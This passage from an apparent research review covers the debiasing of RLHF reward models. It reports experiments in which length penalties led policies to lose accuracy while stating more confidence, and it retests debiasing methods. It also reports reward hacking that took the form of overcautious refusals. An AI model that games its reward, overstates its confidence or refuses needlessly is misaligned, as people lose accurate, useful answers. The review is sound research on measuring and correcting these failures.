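The test set and both reward formulas are the same in every row, so the test scores are too. The outcomes differ because rewarding length also changes whatever tends to accompany it in the policy's responses. Removing the reward for length therefore improves the policy's accuracy when longer responses are less accurate, and reduces it when they are more accurate.

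In the original proof, length and confidence are positively correlated in the two middle cases, so confidence falls. This version reverses the signs to show a policy that shifts towards another surface feature, but the argument holds with either sign.

Another problem is that many benchmarks check only which response gets the higher reward. If removing a feature halves every reward, the ranking stays the same, but the policy behaves as if β had doubled. In the earlier mix of forum and tutor labels, training multiplies the odds of the technical explanation by about 58. Halving every reward would reduce that factor to about 8.

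The proof shows that a fixed test can fail, but it doesn't establish how often this happens. It also assumes that the test responses differ from those of the starting policy. Lamparth and colleagues cite experiments by Wen and colleagues in which accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.75 with policy outcomes under best-of-N and 0.61 under reinforcement learning. A good benchmark score is therefore useful evidence about the policy, but it can't replace testing the policy itself.

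### An experiment with a length penalty

Lamparth and colleagues looked for substitution in an ordinary training run. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO for 600 steps on prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset, using the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. They subtracted a length penalty from the reward:

reward = reward model's score − λ · (number of tokens / 100)

They used four random seeds for each value of λ (0, 4 and 8). To measure confidence, they asked the policies factual questions from TriviaQA and had them state the probability that each answer was correct.

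| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy (MMLU) | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Ability of confidence to identify correct answers | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

The last row gives the probability that the policy is more confident in a randomly chosen correct answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

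The penalty shortened responses as intended, and multiple-choice tests showed no harm. But at λ = 8, TriviaQA accuracy was 15 points lower than without the penalty, while stated confidence was slightly higher. Training without the penalty caused neither change, so reinforcement learning alone doesn't explain them. There was no significant change in sycophancy, measured by how often a policy changed its answer when challenged.

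Lamparth and colleagues classify this as harmful substitution. They say this happens because reward models tend to favour confident responses and a length penalty discourages hedging, which takes extra words.

The evidence that the penalty did harm is stronger than the evidence for this explanation. Confidence rose by only four points, and the researchers didn't test whether the policy had come to rely on confidence to earn its reward. They measured confidence on TriviaQA questions that asked for a probability, whereas the training prompts came from a different dataset. The results also varied between runs. At λ = 8, the 95% confidence interval for TriviaQA accuracy ran from 29% to 52%. An overly strong penalty could have damaged the policy's answers directly and changed its confidence as a side effect.

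The experiment also used only one policy, one reward model and one training dataset. In Li and colleagues' experiments, a policy trained with a fixed length penalty was more accurate than the baseline on TriviaQA, but its accuracy on the mathematics benchmark GSM8K fell from 83.9% to 76.0%. The two penalties aren't directly comparable, because the reward models may use different scales. But both sets of results suggest that a length penalty can do harm that can't be seen from response length, and that this harm may appear in different places.

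Lamparth and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which Miao and colleagues applied the same kind of penalty. The remaining reward hacking took the form of overcautious refusals, almost the opposite of overconfidence. Developers therefore can't easily predict from the feature they removed which one to monitor.

### Two published methods retested

Lamparth and colleagues then tested two published methods for removing length bias, using best-of-N with five reward models. Huang and colleagues' calibration method fits a curve relating reward to length across all responses and subtracts it from the reward. Fein and colleagues' method finds the direction in the reward model's internal representation that distinguishes long from short responses to the same prompt, then removes it.

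The calibration method reduced the average size of the correlation between length and reward from 0.316 to 0.037 when measured in the usual way, across all responses to the AlpacaEval prompts. But among responses to the same prompt, which are what best-of-N compares, the average size rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. The table shows these within-prompt correlations for each reward model, along with the length-controlled win rate of the selected responses against those selected by the unmodified model.

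| Reward model | Correlation, unmodified | Correlation, calibrated | Win rate, calibrated | Correlation, direction removed | Win rate, direction removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeBERTa | 0.168 | 0.048 | 50.4% | 0.005 | 54.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-RM-RB2 | −0.061 | −0.099 | 48.7% | −0.011 | 46.2% |
| Skywork-V2-Llama-8B | 0.134 | −0.065 | 50.1% | 0.087 | 51.5% |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-8B | 0.065 | −0.138 | 48.2% | 0.032 | 51.7% |
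| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 0.088 | −0.228 | 51.2% | 0.041 | 51.8% |

For the three Skywork models, calibration replaced a preference for longer responses with a preference for shorter ones. This result, like Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's, shows why it is important to distinguish variation between prompts from variation among responses to the same prompt.

Removing the direction gave higher win rates for four of the five models. This may be because the method compares responses to the same prompt, as best-of-N does. But it had the lowest win rate of all with Llama-3.1-8B-RM-RB2, although it brought that model's correlation with length close to zero. Reducing the dependence on length therefore doesn't guarantee better selections, even when that dependence is measured among responses to the same prompt.

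### What would count as evidence

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published papers on reducing such biases. None reported enough evidence to show that a method had removed a bias without shifting the policy towards another.

- Five methods lowered the true reward in at least one setting, two of them in the retests above.
- Twelve others improved the trained or selected responses, but their papers didn't report changes across a stated set of other surface features.
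- The remaining thirteen papers didn't measure the effect on the true reward of the policy's responses.

The twelve methods that produced better policies may well be useful even if some of the improvement came with a new bias. The same is true of the two newer methods above. In their main results, Li and colleagues measured the length and quality of their policy's responses but not its confidence or sycophancy. Yang and colleagues' mathematics results show that CausalRM improved accuracy, but not which surface features changed.

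Lamparth and colleagues recommend telling the outcomes apart by optimising a policy against the reward both before and after removing the feature, using best-of-N or a short reinforcement-learning run. They recommend then comparing the two sets of responses on true reward and, at a minimum, on length, confidence and sycophancy. They also recommend reporting how much the scale of the reward changed and repeating the test with at least two different starting policies.

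If removing a feature lowers the true reward, one option is to remove only part of it, testing several amounts. If a partial removal helps, the original correction was too strong, but if no amount helps, the feature probably contained useful information.

Lamparth and colleagues prove that the changes in true reward and surface features are enough to identify the outcome, but this follows almost directly from how they define the outcomes. In practice, the true reward is hard to measure. Mathematics problems have right answers, but assessing a letter of condolence requires careful human judgement, which the reward model was meant to replace. The test also covers only the features that someone thought to measure.

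### When length and tone are part of appropriateness

All of these methods treat the removed feature as irrelevant to what the developer wants. This is reasonable for a meaningless opening phrase, but length and tone can help a response suit its setting. For example, a warm tone suits a letter of condolence but not a legal definition.

Lamparth and colleagues recognise part of this problem, noting that length can contribute directly to the true reward by making a response more comprehensive, and that removing a useful feature is one cause of overcorrection. Applying this argument to contextual appropriateness is an inference, because none of the experiments above compared responses to the same request in different settings.

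Suppose a reward model's input includes a system prompt that identifies the setting as either the physics forum or the children's tutor. The technical explanation of the cat (A) is longer than the simple one (B) and scores half a point higher on correctness. Its extra length adds one point on the forum and subtracts one point with the tutor. If 70% of the data come from the forum, the average weight on length is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

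| Treatment of length | A's lead on the forum | A's lead with the tutor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unchanged | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Subtract the average weight | 1.1 | −0.9 |
| Remove all dependence on length | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Subtracting the average weight on length changes both leads by the same amount, so the reward model still prefers A on the forum and B with the tutor. Removing all dependence on length makes it prefer A in both settings. The second correction scores better on the usual measure of length bias, but it leads the tutor to give a child A, the technical explanation.

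This table describes an ideal version of each method. DIR aims for complete removal, but it reduced the correlation with length only modestly, so it might do much less damage than its ideal version would. A policy could also learn to write simply for children from example answers, or from language features other than length.

Some indirect evidence suggests that the value of a surface feature depends on the setting. Li and colleagues' ordinary reward model favoured longer responses on RM-Bench, while the baseline reward models in Yang and colleagues' mathematics experiments tended to give longer solutions lower scores. Lamparth and colleagues also cite Findeis and colleagues' finding that a rule preferring neutral responses to informative ones agreed with 58.0% of the relevant human choices in PRISM but only 40.8% in data from Chatbot Arena. The datasets differ in their participants as well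 as their prompts, so the setting may not be the only reason for the gap.

Tone raises the same issue. InstructGPT hedged unhelpfully when a user asked about firing a cannonball at a pumpkin, but hedging may be appropriate when a medical question has no settled answer. Removing hedging from the reward everywhere could fix the pumpkin answer but make the medical answer misleadingly confident.

A safer approach would be to estimate the effect of each feature separately for each setting and remove only what raters in that setting don't want. This requires data that record the setting and include enough labels from each one. Developers could test the result on examples like those in Zhou and Li's benchmark. If a reward model chose the right responses less often after debiasing, then debiasing would have removed part of what made those responses appropriate.
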